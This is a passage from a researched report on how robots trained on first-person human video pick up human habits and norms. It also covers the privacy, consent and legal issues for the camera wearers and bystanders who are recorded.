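The largest gains came in sorting cans and packing boxes, where the person's arm often crossed the robot's path. After training with a person, π0.5 pulled back all 92 times the person's arm entered its workspace while the robot was acting. GR00T N1.6 pulled back in about 102 of 110 such cases and collided in the rest. Policies trained without a person collided much more often.

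Having no collisions in 92 cases is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 percent. At that rate, a robot that shared a table with someone would hit them once or twice in a day with 50 such encounters. The same person took part in all of these attempts. In another test with two people, π0.5 avoided a collision in 44 of 46 cases, and both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time.

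An early version of the can-sorting data suggests that the operators' reactions mattered as well as the person's presence. When the person came close, those operators stopped the robot's arm instead of pulling it back, and the policy trained on their demonstrations often collided. After Song and colleagues told the operators to pull the arm back, the policy learned to avoid the person. The researchers give no collision rates for the early version, so this is an observation from development, not a controlled result. But it is close to what one would expect if a robot copies how its demonstrators react, including reactions nobody intended to teach.

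In the bread task, a copied courtesy became a fault. The instruction told the robot all it needed to put the bread away by naming the right container, for example the second from the left, but in the demonstrations the operator waited for the person to point before moving. The robot learned to wait too, sometimes for up to four minutes, although no one in the training data had taken more than 30 seconds to point. It kept waiting even when nobody was at the table.

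### Copying the order of work

The order in which someone puts away two objects is a purer example of a habit, because either order leaves the same tidy table. In *JEDI*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simulated robot would copy that order. Their policy receives one or more demonstrations just before it starts and imitates them without further training. Because the demonstrations are long, a network first compresses each one into a short summary.

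When the researchers trained this network only to help the policy match recorded movements, the robot followed the demonstrated order in 52.2 percent of attempts. Guessing between the two possible orders would do about as well, so ordinary imitation did not preserve the habit here. The researchers then trained the network to predict what the robot's camera would see at the next stage of the task. They also penalized it if its prediction did not get worse when they swapped in a demonstration of the same task done in a different manner. With this training, the robot followed the demonstrated order in 84.1 percent of attempts.

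Another version was trained to distinguish demonstrations only by their order. The robot still matched the demonstrated grasp height in 70.5 percent of attempts, compared with 52.2 percent for a method that used the same labels but made no predictions. Training a robot to attend to one part of a person's manner can therefore pass on another part that nobody singled out. Liang and colleagues warn that a policy that follows demonstrations more closely will also follow harmful ones more closely.

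Instructions can correct some of these habits. When the instruction specified one sequence and the demonstrations showed the other, the robot followed the instruction in 78.8 percent of attempts. An owner could therefore tell a robot to put the glasses away before the knives, but would first have to notice the habit and be able to describe it.

### Whether variety or later training removes habits

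When the data includes thousands of people, individual quirks probably cancel out. If one cook in 50 taps the spoon on the rim of the pot three times, the robot will rarely do so.

A policy trained on video of many people keeps the habits that most of them share. About 89 percent of people are right-handed, and a policy trained with flow matching reproduces alternatives roughly as often as they occur in the data, so it would use the right hand about nine times in ten when the image gives no reason to prefer either hand. In a small test on a real robot, Liang and colleagues supplied videos of human hands that showed different goals. The robot followed the majority in 10 of 15 attempts.

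Wang and colleagues found a bias of this kind, toward the right hand, when they tested vision-language models with ENACT. When putting images in order, GPT-5 mini mistook 9.38 percent of changes involving the simulated robot's left hand for right-hand changes, but only 4.67 percent of right-hand changes for left-hand ones. ENACT doesn't test whether a robot built on such a model would reach for things with the wrong hand.

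Variety also helps less if the picture reveals who is acting. Let h be a habit and k a group of camera wearers, such as shop workers or people at home. The policy learns

p(h | o) = Σₖ p(k | o) p(h | o, k)

where p(k | o) is how likely the picture o is to come from group k. Suppose 80 percent of the footage comes from busy shops, where wearers step back from a reaching colleague 20 percent of the time, and 20 percent comes from homes, where they do so 90 percent of the time. In a picture that could come from either, the policy steps back with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34. If a visible shop counter makes it 95 percent likely that the picture comes from a shop, the probability falls to about 0.24. The considerate behavior filmed in homes then has little effect on a robot in a shop. This is useful where the two places really have different norms, but harmful if the shop workers were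 simply in a hurry.

Robot demonstrations later in training may not replace what a robot learned from human video. In the schedule that Zheng and colleagues used for EgoScale, about 88 percent of the training examples, counting repeats of the same footage, came in the first stage, on human video, and less than 1 percent came in the last, on robot demonstrations. These percentages don't settle the question, because the last examples a network trains on often affect it more than earlier ones.

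Robots seem to pick up at least one trait from how people move. Zheng and colleagues noticed that policies first trained on human video moved more smoothly on the Unitree G1, even after training on demonstrations from that robot, though they didn't measure the smoothness. Smooth movement is welcome, but an unwelcome trait could persist in the same way.

Later training probably overrides habits only in the situations it covers. A hundred demonstrations of unscrewing a bottle can change how a robot turns the cap. But if nobody else reaches for the bottle in those demonstrations, the robot gets no new example of what to do when someone does. Teleoperators also have their own habits, as shown by the operators who stopped instead of pulling back.

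On the can and bread tasks, Song and colleagues tested a policy trained on demonstrations both with and without a person. It had the highest success rate whether or not a person was present, and it no longer waited for a gesture when nobody was there. Robot data recorded without people therefore doesn't have to erase considerate behavior. But the researchers trained on both kinds of data together, and they leave open whether such behavior would survive later training on a new task whose demonstrations show no people.

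### Rolling stops

Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without fully stopping. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because its driver-assistance software could do the same. At some junctions where every road has a stop sign, the cars could roll through at up to 5.6 miles per hour if they detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

Tesla's engineers had programmed this as a feature, so the recall is not evidence that the software copied the habit from drivers. Because they had written it, the engineers knew the top speed and the conditions under which the car would roll, and could turn the feature off with a software update. If a network had learned the habit from recordings, its developers would have to discover the behavior in tests, then retrain the network or add a separate rule.

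The example also shows the difference between what people usually do, which imitation copies, and what they think others should do. Even if most drivers in a dataset roll through stop signs, that is not evidence that pedestrians accept it.

### Recognizing a norm and acting on it

A robot might avoid copying people's lapses if it could recognize what the situation called for. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu et al., 2025) tests whether vision-language models can do this, using 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 clips from Ego4D. For each question, the model must choose the most appropriate of five things the camera wearer could do next, and the best reason for it. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. The norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance, and the accepted answer is to get to dry ground first.

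The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right reason in 53.7 percent of questions, compared with 92.4 percent for people. Without the video, it scored 22.1 percent, slightly worse than giving the same answer every time. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better. The way Rezaei and colleagues built the test also raised the human score. They discarded 58 percent of the candidate questions, had two people check each remaining one, and settled any disagreements themselves, so the norms in the test are clearer than many everyday ones.

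In a sample of 100 tasks, more than 70 percent of the models' errors came from misjudging norms and less than 25 percent from misreading the scene. The models often identified what was happening but still chose badly, for example by putting politeness before safety. Giving the models similar examples from the benchmark raised their scores on new questions by about 10 percent and nearly doubled their scores on robotics videos. This suggests that examples of good conduct can help if someone has labeled them as good.

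A high score would still not show that a robot behaves well, because a robot can produce a sensible plan and then act against it. Sinha and colleagues call this failure reasoning-action misalignment. For example, a VLA might generate text saying that one shouldn't reach across a diner's plate, but do it anyway because it learned its arm movements from videos of waiters who do.

### Learning caution from careful people

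One method tries to get caution from video more directly. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, estimate how risky it is to bring one object near another, such as a cup of water near a laptop. They start from Bayes' rule. For a given pair of objects,

P(safe | closer than d) = P(closer than d | safe) × P(safe) / P(closer than d)

The first factor on the right comes from video. One participant was told to carry objects safely around other objects in the way, and software measured the distances. Seven videos of up to two minutes each were enough. The paper doesn't describe the videos as first-person. The second factor comes from a language model, which rated about 60,000 pairs of everyday objects from unsafe to safe.

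Suppose the cup came within 20 cm of the laptop in 5 percent of the safe footage, and the language model estimates a 0.4 probability that the pair is safe. The product is 0.02. If the cup came equally close to a cereal box in 60 percent of the footage, and the model's estimate for that pair is 0.9, the product is 0.54. A lower product means more risk, so the robot should keep the cup farther from the laptop than from the cereal box.

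The denominator is how often the objects get that close across all cases, safe and unsafe. Chen and colleagues say they can't compute this without unsafe examples, which they don't have. They assume instead that it doesn't depend on which objects are involved, and leave it out. That is reasonable for their recordings, in which the participant steered around an object that was in the way. It would be a poor assumption for ordinary first-person video, where a cup may stay far from a laptop all day because the laptop is in another room, and a knife may spend hours near a stove because kitchens have both.

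The method still produced movements that people considered careful. In 16 robot experiments, 14 raters compared its path with a human operator's and those of two imitation policies trained on about 30 careful demonstrations. They ranked the method's path first in 134 of 224 comparisons, the human operator's in 62, and each imitation policy's in fewer than 15. The policies had so few demonstrations that this is weak evidence against imitation in general, but it shows that a policy trained on careful behavior may not seem careful to people.

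A video rarely shows whether someone was avoiding a thing or had no reason to go near it, as with the bleach that the woman in the kitchen didn't use. People may also stop and wait because of a sound behind them that the camera doesn't record. Song and colleagues dealt with this by banning any signal between the operator and the person that the cameras couldn't record, but ordinary recordings are made without such a rule.

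None of the experiments described here directly tests whether a person's values pass from first-person video to a robot, and there may be no such test yet. Song and colleagues used teleoperated robots, and Chen and colleagues relied on a language model for much of the judgment about danger. A direct test could film two groups of people doing the same task in the same kitchen, with only one group making room for others. Researchers would train a policy on each group's video, check that only the robot trained on the considerate group makes room for others, and then give each robot the pan of hot oil. If the robot trained on the considerate group still pulled back sharply, it would have learned to move like them without learning their concern for others.

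### Whose conduct the recordings sample

The habits and norms a robot could learn depend on who wore the cameras. Zheng and colleagues list where their general human video comes from:

| Setting | Share of hours |
|---|---|
| Retail and consumer goods | 20.1% |
| Fashion | 11.8% |
| Repair services | 11.5% |
| Food and beverage | 11.5% |
| Homes | 9.5% |
| Construction and hardware | 7.7% |
| Food processing | 6.7% |
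| Printing and design | 4.4% |

The rest falls into many smaller categories, including education and health care. Shops account for about twice as much footage as homes, even though household chores are among the most common uses developers have in mind.

This hardly matters for the skill of picking up a jar, but it could matter a good deal for conduct. A shop assistant may open any drawer and rearrange any shelf as part of the job, but the same behavior would be intrusive in someone's home. Shop workers may also move faster and stand closer together than people do in their own kitchens. Only a small share of the video comes from health care, where many people would most want a robot to be gentle and to respect their privacy.

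The datasets designed to teach conduct draw on even fewer people. About ten employees of one institution appear in HABIT, and one person supplied all the video for the risk estimates. When people of two other builds replaced the usual person in HABIT's tests, π0.5's average success rate fell from 75.8 to 64.2 percent. The robots still pulled back reliably, but they misread pointing gestures more often. A robot can therefore serve some people worse than others even if it has learned the right norm.

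Sinha and colleagues list population bias among the risks of using human video and warn that it compounds with other problems, such as differences between human and robot bodies. Recording a wider range of people would help, but it wouldn't settle which of them the robot should imitate. For example, people in one region might greet a visitor before carrying on with their work, while people in another might finish the job first. Someone would still have to decide which norm the robot follows, and the owner or the visitor may be better placed to do so than the company that collected the data.

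### Checking copied actions and learning from bad examples

Developers don't have to accept every action that a robot copies. Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMimic*, built a robot that checks each movement before making it. The robot watches one video of a person doing a household task, filmed from the outside, and turns the person's motion into a first attempt. It then considers variations on that motion. For each one, a set of networks trained in simulation estimates the chance of particular failures, such as hitting something, pressing too hard or losing its grip:

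Q(s, a) = maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Here Qᵢ is the estimated risk of failure type i if the robot takes action a in situation s. A movement's score is its highest risk, so a 2 percent chance of a collision and a 30 percent chance of dropping the pot give a score of 0.3. If every variation scores too high, the robot undoes its last movement and tries another way. After 50 unsuccessful actions, it goes back and changes its grip.

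Across seven tasks, a human monitor judged 14.2 percent of actions unsafe when the robot explored without the check, and 0.6 percent with it. The robot also had to grip objects differently from the person in six of the seven tasks. For instance, people usually held the pot in a way that would have made the robot's arm hit the edge of the sink. Checking can therefore remove dangerous movements as well as human habits that don't suit a robot's body.

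The check covers only failures that someone has listed and simulated. Bahety and colleagues list collisions, excessive force and dropped objects, but not reaching across a person's plate or putting a tasting spoon back in the soup. Backing up also doesn't help after an irreversible mistake, such as dropping a glass.

Burnwal and colleagues take a different approach, learning what to avoid from examples of bad conduct. Their method needs a large set of competent demonstrations, some of them unsafe, and a small set that someone has marked as undesirable. They give the example of recordings of drivers who run red lights. A network assigns a cost to every action, and training pushes the total cost C of an undesirable recording N above that of an ordinary recording U:

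p(N is worse than U) = e^C(N) / (e^C(N) + e^C(U))

If the totals are 3 and 1, the network gives an 88 percent chance that N is worse. The policy then imitates the large set, as in behavior cloning, but must keep its expected cost below a limit. In simulated navigation and movement tasks, it learned safer behavior than competing methods and performed the tasks about as well. Burnwal and colleagues didn't use video, so the method would need further work before it could learn from recordings of kitchens.

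This would give companies a reason to keep first-person clips they now throw away. Clips in which the wearer knocks over a colleague's cup, or startles her by reaching past her, would be useful bad examples. But if most of the clips marked as bad come from crowded workshops, the network may learn to penalize crowded rooms rather than reaching past people. Pairs of clips filmed in the same room would help, with the wearer reaching past a colleague in one and waiting for her to finish in the other.

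## Privacy and consent of the people recorded

First-person recording exposes bystanders, whom the camera shows directly, and the wearer, whose hands and surroundings are visible even if her face is not. Clips in which a wearer startles a colleague could teach a robot to wait its turn, but using them means storing footage of a colleague who may never have agreed to be recorded. People can also sometimes tell from a robot model which recordings it was trained on.

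### What the footage shows of bystanders

A head camera films whatever the wearer turns towards. In a kitchen, that can include a child doing homework, a letter on the counter or a visitor in the doorway. Pronto, an Indian company, sends domestic workers to customers' homes. SFLC.in's *The unspoken cost of advancing Physical AI* describes these workers wearing cameras as they washed dishes, folded laundry, cleaned and prepared meals. Pronto warns in its terms that its recordings may capture family members, domestic staff, visitors and children.

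Software can also infer private facts from a combination of objects that each seem harmless. *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that detects a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen, and infers that someone has diabetes. The paper is about robots in use, but stored video of the same home would support the same inference.

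In a factory, the bystanders are mostly colleagues. The Wire's *Told to train AI models, Indian workers fought back*, first published on openDemocracy, describes a startup called Egolab.AI that offered factory owners free efficiency reports in return for letting it put cameras on garment workers. The reports were based on the same footage. A sample report attributed 51 percent of idle time to socializing and noted that workers from other stations had gathered near one camera's wearer between 2:00 and 3:30 p.m. Workers who never wore a camera could therefore still appear in a report on idleness.

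Egolab promises in its documents to blur faces and mute voices in the data it passes on. Workers at one factory pried open the cameras, played the memory cards on their phones and heard everything they had said. Both accounts can be true if Egolab edits the recordings later, but then an unedited copy exists for some time. Similarly, ACE-Ego-0's filter keeps clips with clear faces out of the training data but doesn't delete them from the original collections.

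### What it reveals about a wearer whose face never appears

*EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much software can tell from first-person video about the people wearing the camera, who may feel anonymous because it points away from them. The tests used 5,625 clips of more than 800 people from Ego-Exo4D, and 4,000 clips that 112 people recorded in their homes for another collection, Charades-Ego.

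The benchmark has seven tasks. In three, a model has to guess the wearer's gender, race and age group. In the other four, it has to find more first-person video of the same wearer, third-person video of the wearer, video from the same place, or third-person video of the same moment. The table shows the best results on Ego-Exo4D. For the four search tasks, the figure is how often the model's top choice was right.

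| What the model had to recover | Guessing | General model as it comes | After extra training on labeled video |
|---|---|---|---|
| gender | 61% | 73% | 72% |
| race | 54% | 65% | 72% |
| age group | 79% | 80% | 81% |
| the wearer, in other first-person video | 0.6% | 5% | 81% |
| the wearer, in outside video | 0.6% | 7% | 50% |
| the place | – | 29% | 89% |
| the moment, in outside video | 0.1% | 2% | 15% |

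Guessing means always naming the most common group in the first three rows, and picking a clip at random in the others.

According to the paper's summary, general models can recover identity, scene, gender and race with 70 to 80 percent accuracy, even without extra training. The detailed results support this only for gender. Without extra training, the models rarely identified the camera wearer and recognized the scene less than a third of the time. With extra training, they did both more than 80 percent of the time. The age result means little, because always guessing the most common age group would have been almost as accurate.

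Needing labeled video is a much bigger obstacle for a stranger who finds one clip online than for a company that has thousands of recordings and knows who wore which headset. Models trained on Ego-Exo4D also identified the right wearer 72 percent of the time in a different dataset, Charades-Ego, although their accuracy at guessing gender fell to 56 percent at best.

These figures may not hold for much larger collections. In the Ego-Exo4D test, about one clip in 175 showed the right person. A search through 100,000 wearers would probably fail more often, because it would include many more people with similar hands and kitchens. The gender and race labels are also rough, because paid annotators assigned them from outside video, with only two choices for gender and three for race. A correct guess therefore means that the model's answer matched the annotators' label.

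The models focused particularly on the wearer's hands. This makes the problem hard to fix, because robot developers need to see the hands. Phantom and Masquerade, the methods that draw a robot over the person's arm, would hide the skin and the shape of the hand but leave the room visible. The movements themselves may also identify someone. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that recognized wearers from their head or hand movements.

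### What a trained model reveals about its training data

Even if a company never releases its videos, a robot trained on them may reveal whether a particular recording was in its training data. Testing for this is called membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, May 2026) trained robot models on half of the demonstrations in four sets of simulated tasks from LIBERO, then checked whether the models' behavior distinguished that half from the rest.

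It did, because a model reproduces actions from its training data more closely than other actions. The scores below give the probability that a randomly chosen training example ranks as more familiar than one not used in training. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the tester could examine | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| the model's action at a single moment, compared with the recorded one | 0.92 | 0.97 |
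| the same comparison over a whole demonstration | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| the model's actions over a whole demonstration, without the recorded ones | 1.00 | 0.61 |

None of these tests needed access to the model's internals. The last row also shows that leakage depends on the model. OpenVLA's actions alone revealed its training data almost perfectly, while π0-FAST's revealed little unless the tester also had the recorded actions.

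Peng and colleagues tested models in fine-tuning, the final, specialized stage of training, using simulated robot demonstrations rather than human video. For one set of tasks, OpenVLA trained on 216 demonstrations for 25,000 steps, with 128 examples per step. That is nearly 15,000 examples per demonstration, so the same moments were repeated many times. Training on large collections of human video usually repeats each clip far less. Peng and colleagues note that less repetition makes membership inference harder with large language models, so the near-perfect scores probably don't extend to a model's first stage of training on a million hours of video.

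The risk is likely to be higher when a developer adapts a robot to one home or task with a few dozen recordings. HumanEgo's policies, which learn a task from 30 minutes of one person's video, are closer to the tested case than Human-1M is. A tester still needs a copy of the recording and can't use the method to recreate a video they don't have. The main harm comes when the fact that someone took part is private, for example if the recording shows a nurse caring for a patient.

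The same technique could help the people recorded. A seamstress who suspected that her factory had sold her footage could test a robot model for signs that it had trained on the footage, and a research group could check whether a company had used its dataset without permission. Such an audit has to allow for false alarms. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of unused moments, Peng and colleagues' test caught about 70 percent of the moments OpenVLA had trained on. If an auditor checked 10,000 moments and the model had trained on 100 of them, the test would flag about 70 of those and 99 of the others, so most of the flags would be wrong. Whole demonstrations give much stronger evidence than single moments. But the seamstress would need a copy of her footage, which the factory may not give her, and nobody has shown that the audit works for human video.

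Making it harder to tell what data a robot was trained on usually makes the robot perform worse. When Peng and colleagues added noise to OpenVLA's actions or rounded them off, leakage fell, but so did task performance, because precise movements need exact action values. Randomly switching off parts of the network while it ran worked better. It lowered the single-moment score from about 0.92 to 0.72, with a success rate of 67 percent. Stopping training early helped less. After 1,000 steps, the score was already 0.80, while the success rate was only 60 percent, compared with about 70 percent later in training.

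Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It adds randomness during training so that including a person's data can't change the result much. For any set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here M is the training procedure, D is the dataset with the seamstress's footage, and D′ is the same dataset without it. With ε = 0.1 and δ close to zero, an outcome that had a 10 percent chance without her footage has at most about an 11 percent chance with it. The guarantee protects her only if D′ leaves out all of her recordings. If it leaves out just one clip, the other few hundred can still reveal information about her. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, note that setting ε for complex interactions between people and robots is still difficult.

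### What blurring faces protects

Blurring faces is the most common protection, and it may have very little effect on how well robots perform. Song and colleagues trained one π0.5 policy on their HABIT demonstrations with the original video and another with everyone's face blurred. Each policy made 20 attempts at each of six tasks beside a person.

| Task | Original video | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|
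| Lift dishes | 95% | 95% |
| Dust a shelf | 45% | 50% |
| Sort cans | 65% | 70% |
| Pack a box | 85% | 90% |
| Serve a donut | 95% | 95% |
| Store bread | 70% | 75% |

The robot succeeded in 95 of 120 attempts with blurred faces and 91 of 120 without blurring. No task differed by more than one attempt in 20, and the blurred version did better wherever the two differed. These results rule out a large loss in performance from blurring, but not a loss of a few percentage points. Failures to yield, wait or follow gestures were equally common in both versions.

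The result makes sense because these tasks depended on where the person's arms were and where they pointed. It might not hold for a robot that has to notice a worried expression or tell where someone is looking. Still, developers have little reason to keep bystanders' faces for the kinds of tasks they now record.

Blurring faces did not make the people in HABIT anonymous. The released video still shows their bodies, clothes and gestures, which Song and colleagues kept because the robot learns from them. A coworker could probably recognize someone from these. The video has no sound, so conversations can't be heard. In first-person footage, blurring faces does even less to protect the camera wearer, whose own face wasn't visible anyway. The footage still shows her hands, her kitchen and what time she usually starts cooking.

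### Filters that follow personal wishes

People disagree about what is private. In *EgoVeil*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 10 people to wear smart glasses in daily life and then mark anything in their recordings that they wanted hidden. Three hid shipping labels because the labels showed names and addresses, but two others were happy to share unopened packages. The same person could also treat similar objects differently, depending on what the objects revealed at the time.

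EgoVeil tries to learn these preferences. One model describes each part of the image, and another compares the description with the wearer's earlier decisions. The system then keeps the part, masks it or prompts the wearer to decide. In the main test, the system began with no information about the wearer and learned from each clip before the next. It masked 84 percent of what people wanted hidden. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to things people wanted hidden and things they didn't, was 92 percent. In a separate comparison, balanced accuracy was 57 percent without a record of the wearer's decisions and 96 percent with the full record.

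An 84 percent rate leaves about one private item in six unmasked, and a single readable address can be enough to find someone. The filter also adapts to the wearer's preferences rather than the bystander's, so a wearer who doesn't mind showing her neighbor's mail could cause it to leave the neighbor's address visible. In a factory, someone would have to decide whether the worker or the employer sets the preferences. Wang and Zhang designed EgoVeil to keep video useful for smart-glasses assistants, so it is unclear how much worse a robot would learn from masked footage.

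Christie and colleagues deal with a different leak, which arises after a robot has learned one person's habits. Suppose a family teaches its robot how they like their dinner. Anyone who can run that robot's policy could watch what it makes and learn what they eat, perhaps including a medical diet. In their method, PRoP, the robot shows its personal behavior only to someone who supplies the right key, such as a password. A small network turns the key k into a list of numbers δ(k), which then rescales the signals z inside the policy:

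z′ = f(W · diag(δ(k)) · z + b)

W and b are the layer's ordinary weights, and f is a fixed function. If two signals are 2 and 3 and the key produces multipliers of 0.5 and −0.8, the layer receives 1 and −2.4. Training teaches the policy to act on the owner's preferences when given her key, and to behave like the general model when given no key or a wrong one, even one that is off by a single bit.

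In a test with 12 people, a robot arm assembled sandwiches that each person had ordered under a password. PRoP leaked significantly less about their orders than one alternative method. It also leaked less on average than another, though that difference could be due to chance. In simulation, a single network could hold the preferences of about 16 users before performance began to fall. PRoP is useful for a robot that several people share, but it doesn't stop the manufacturer from keeping the demonstrations that taught the robot their preferences, and it doesn't protect people in the footage used to train the general model.

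### What wearers earn and what they know

These technical protections matter less to someone who doesn't know what the camera is for. In October 2026, Hadid and Khandekar reported from a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, where Shoba Kirubakaran was packing aprons while wearing a GoPro. It was the third time someone had told her to wear one. She learned from the reporters that the footage was meant to train robots to do her job. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. She has worked there for ten years and earns $90 a month for a six-day week, or roughly 40 cents an hour.

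Her case doesn't seem unusual. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation* summarizes a *Guardian* investigation, which found that factories received money for the recordings while workers reported no extra pay. At the two factories near Delhi in The Wire's report, workers wore Egolab's cameras for two weeks and got a carton of mango drink. Human resources staff at one factory told workers that clients would see the quality of their work and place more orders. A manager there later admitted that senior management hadn't told the staff the real purpose either.

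Other recorders know what the video is for and are paid to make it. In the Newslaundry article *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, Kava and Sigamany (2026) report that Instawork, a San Francisco staffing company, pays stallholders in one Indian market to wear cameras, though some said the pay kept changing. A tailor named Sushmitha said the company had told her that the robot might one day take over her work. She owns her shop, so she could turn the offer down without losing her job.

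People who film chores at home also tend to know that they are making training data. Geo News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) describes a housewife who earns just over two dollars for an hour of video, about five times Kirubakaran's hourly wage. Rest of World reports on a "data collection neighborhood" in China where residents film their housework for money. One stay-at-home worker in China recorded for six hours a day at 20 yuan (about $3) an hour, twice the bonus that the garment factory offered Zhang Li.

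American companies pay more for at least some of this work. According to Humanoid Guide's *Gig Workforce Emerges to Train Humanoid Robots*, the startup Micro1 pays around $15 an hour for videos of chores from contractors in more than 50 countries, including Kenya, the Philippines, India and Brazil. The Americans Objectways pays to film their housework can also choose the job and the room, while many Indian factory workers can choose neither.

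These rates aren't fully comparable, because a company may pay only for usable video and not for the time spent making it, and contractors may have to buy their own equipment or re-record rejected clips. Even a good hourly rate is a single payment for footage the buyer can use for years.

### Whether an employee can refuse

In its pitch to factory owners, Egolab said that wearing the cameras was voluntary and that workers could withdraw at any time. Workers at the two Delhi-area factories contradicted this. Veena Devi took off her headset because it gave her headaches, but her supervisor kept telling her to put it back on. Senior managers called to ask why people weren't wearing the cameras for the whole shift.

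The workers resisted anyway. Some quietly stopped wearing the headsets, or kept taking them off and putting them on again to spoil the footage. A manager said that most people who took one off to go to the toilet didn't put it back on, and that nobody wore a camera for all eight hours. The factories dropped the trial after two weeks. This happened during a wave of strikes over pay, and workers at the larger factory had stopped work twice, so the case is weak evidence that an individual could have refused safely, though it does suggest that refusing is easier when many people do it at once.

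Payment doesn't ensure that consent is freely given either. If nearly everyone on Zhang Li's floor wears a camera, a seamstress who doesn't may worry about how her manager sees her. Rest of World reports that JD.com plans to recruit 100,000 of its own employees, along with 500,000 outside workers. Refusing may be harder for the employees, who would still have to work for the same boss, than for the outside workers, who would lose some extra income.

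Song and colleagues handled consent more carefully for HABIT. The participants were also employees and received only their normal salary, but each signed a form that listed the cameras, the risks and the plan to publish the video for anyone to reuse. The form stated that refusing or withdrawing would not affect their job evaluations, and they could complain to an ethics reviewer outside their chain of command. They worked for 45 minutes at a time, then rested for 15.

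That is much better than a carton of juice, but the ethics review was internal and the employer still wanted the data. A stronger test of free choice would be whether any employees refused and what happened to them afterwards. If every worker in a large factory agrees, the employer should question whether they felt free to refuse.

### Whether a bystander can consent

A wearer can at least take the camera off, but a colleague at the next table can only move out of view and may not know the camera is on.

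Pronto's arrangement shows how easily consent can be limited to the customer, leaving out the other people in the home. In May 2026, after a report that Pronto was filming inside homes to train AI, the company admitted it but described the recording as a pilot that reached 0.1 percent of its customers and required their consent. Rai (2026) reports that the news still made customers worry about privacy in their homes. Under the company's terms, the customer agrees to tell relatives, staff and visitors about the camera "where reasonably practicable". Telling people about the camera does not amount to getting their consent, and a cook who works for the customer may find it hard to object.

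The Human Rights Research Center points out that Pronto's privacy rules also focus on the customer and largely leave out the worker who wears the camera. Consent can therefore differ among people recorded in the same kitchen. The customer has agreed, the worker may have had to agree or lose her job, and a grandmother at the table may have heard about the recording from her son.

Some bystanders can't give meaningful consent. Rest of World mentions a Chinese elderly care center where staff have worn head cameras at work. Some residents of such centers may have dementia, and they can't easily leave while someone is washing or feeding them. A relative could decide for them, but recording in an empty room or with actors would usually be better.

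In ordinary homes and workshops, developers could reduce the problem without asking everyone who walks past for consent. They could put a visible light on the camera, keep recording out of bedrooms and break rooms, leave the microphone off, and let anyone nearby ask for the last few minutes to be deleted. Pronto's terms already include areas where workers may not record unless the customer separately agrees. With these measures, developers would lose some of the footage of people interacting, which robots most need to learn how to behave around others. Paying people to take part in those scenes, as Song and colleagues did, avoids most of this conflict but produces much less data.

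### What withdrawal means after training

A seamstress who agrees to be recorded may change her mind a year later. By then, her video may have been cut into labeled clips, used to estimate her hand positions, and used to train a robot model, slightly influencing millions of its parameters. Deleting the original file would not delete the clips or hand positions, or remove the video's influence on the model.

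The HABIT consent form is unusually clear about withdrawal. If someone withdraws before the dataset is public, Song and colleagues delete the person's video and everything derived from it, including backups. If someone withdraws after publication, they remove the person's recordings from every copy they control within 14 business days and stop using them in their own training, but they can't recall copies others have already downloaded. Removing recordings from future training also doesn't change models already trained on them.

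The surest way to remove a recorded person's influence from a model is to retrain it without their data. That is feasible for a policy based on 30 minutes of video, but few companies would repeat training on hundreds of thousands of hours because one person asked. Researchers are trying to remove the influence of selected data without retraining from scratch, a technique called machine unlearning. Zhang and colleagues list verifiable selective erasure as an open problem for household robots, because removing one piece of knowledge can damage others.

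Membership inference could help check whether a recorded person's data has been erased from a model. If the test can no longer distinguish that person's recordings from similar ones the model wasn't trained on, that is some evidence that the erasure worked. It isn't proof, since a better test might still find traces.

Regulators can order a company to delete models trained on people's data, as well as the data itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models developed with users' photos, after finding that the company had misled those users. A company that expects such an order has good reason to record whose footage went into each model. Without that record, it can't fully honor a person's withdrawal of consent.

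### The law in the EU, Illinois and India

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The EgoPrivacy results suggest that first-person video often counts as such information even if it shows no faces. A company based in the EU has to follow the GDPR wherever the people in its data live, so an EU-based robot maker that trained on footage from Karur would have to give Kirubakaran the same protection as a worker in Berlin.

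Consent under the GDPR has to be free, specific and informed, and withdrawing it has to be as easy as giving it. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that employees can rarely consent freely, because they depend on their employer. An employer could rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, but it would have to weigh them against the workers' rights, inform the workers and let them object. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state explicitly that legitimate interests can be a legal basis for AI development.

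Bystanders also have rights under the GDPR. In a Swedish case about ticket inspectors with body cameras, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2025 that the transport company had to inform passengers at the time of recording. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but that exemption wouldn't cover a company that pays people to film their chores.

The regulation may also apply to the trained robot model. In December 2024, the authorities said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. Peng and colleagues' results would make it hard to claim this for a model fine-tuned on a few hundred demonstrations of real people. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order the developer to change or even delete it.

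Illinois has a narrower law with stronger remedies for individuals. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act covers scans of hand or face geometry, among other things. Before collecting such data, a company must explain in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep it, and get a signed release. An employer may make signing a condition of the job, so a worker who refuses may lose the job. The act also prohibits companies from selling or profiting from the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

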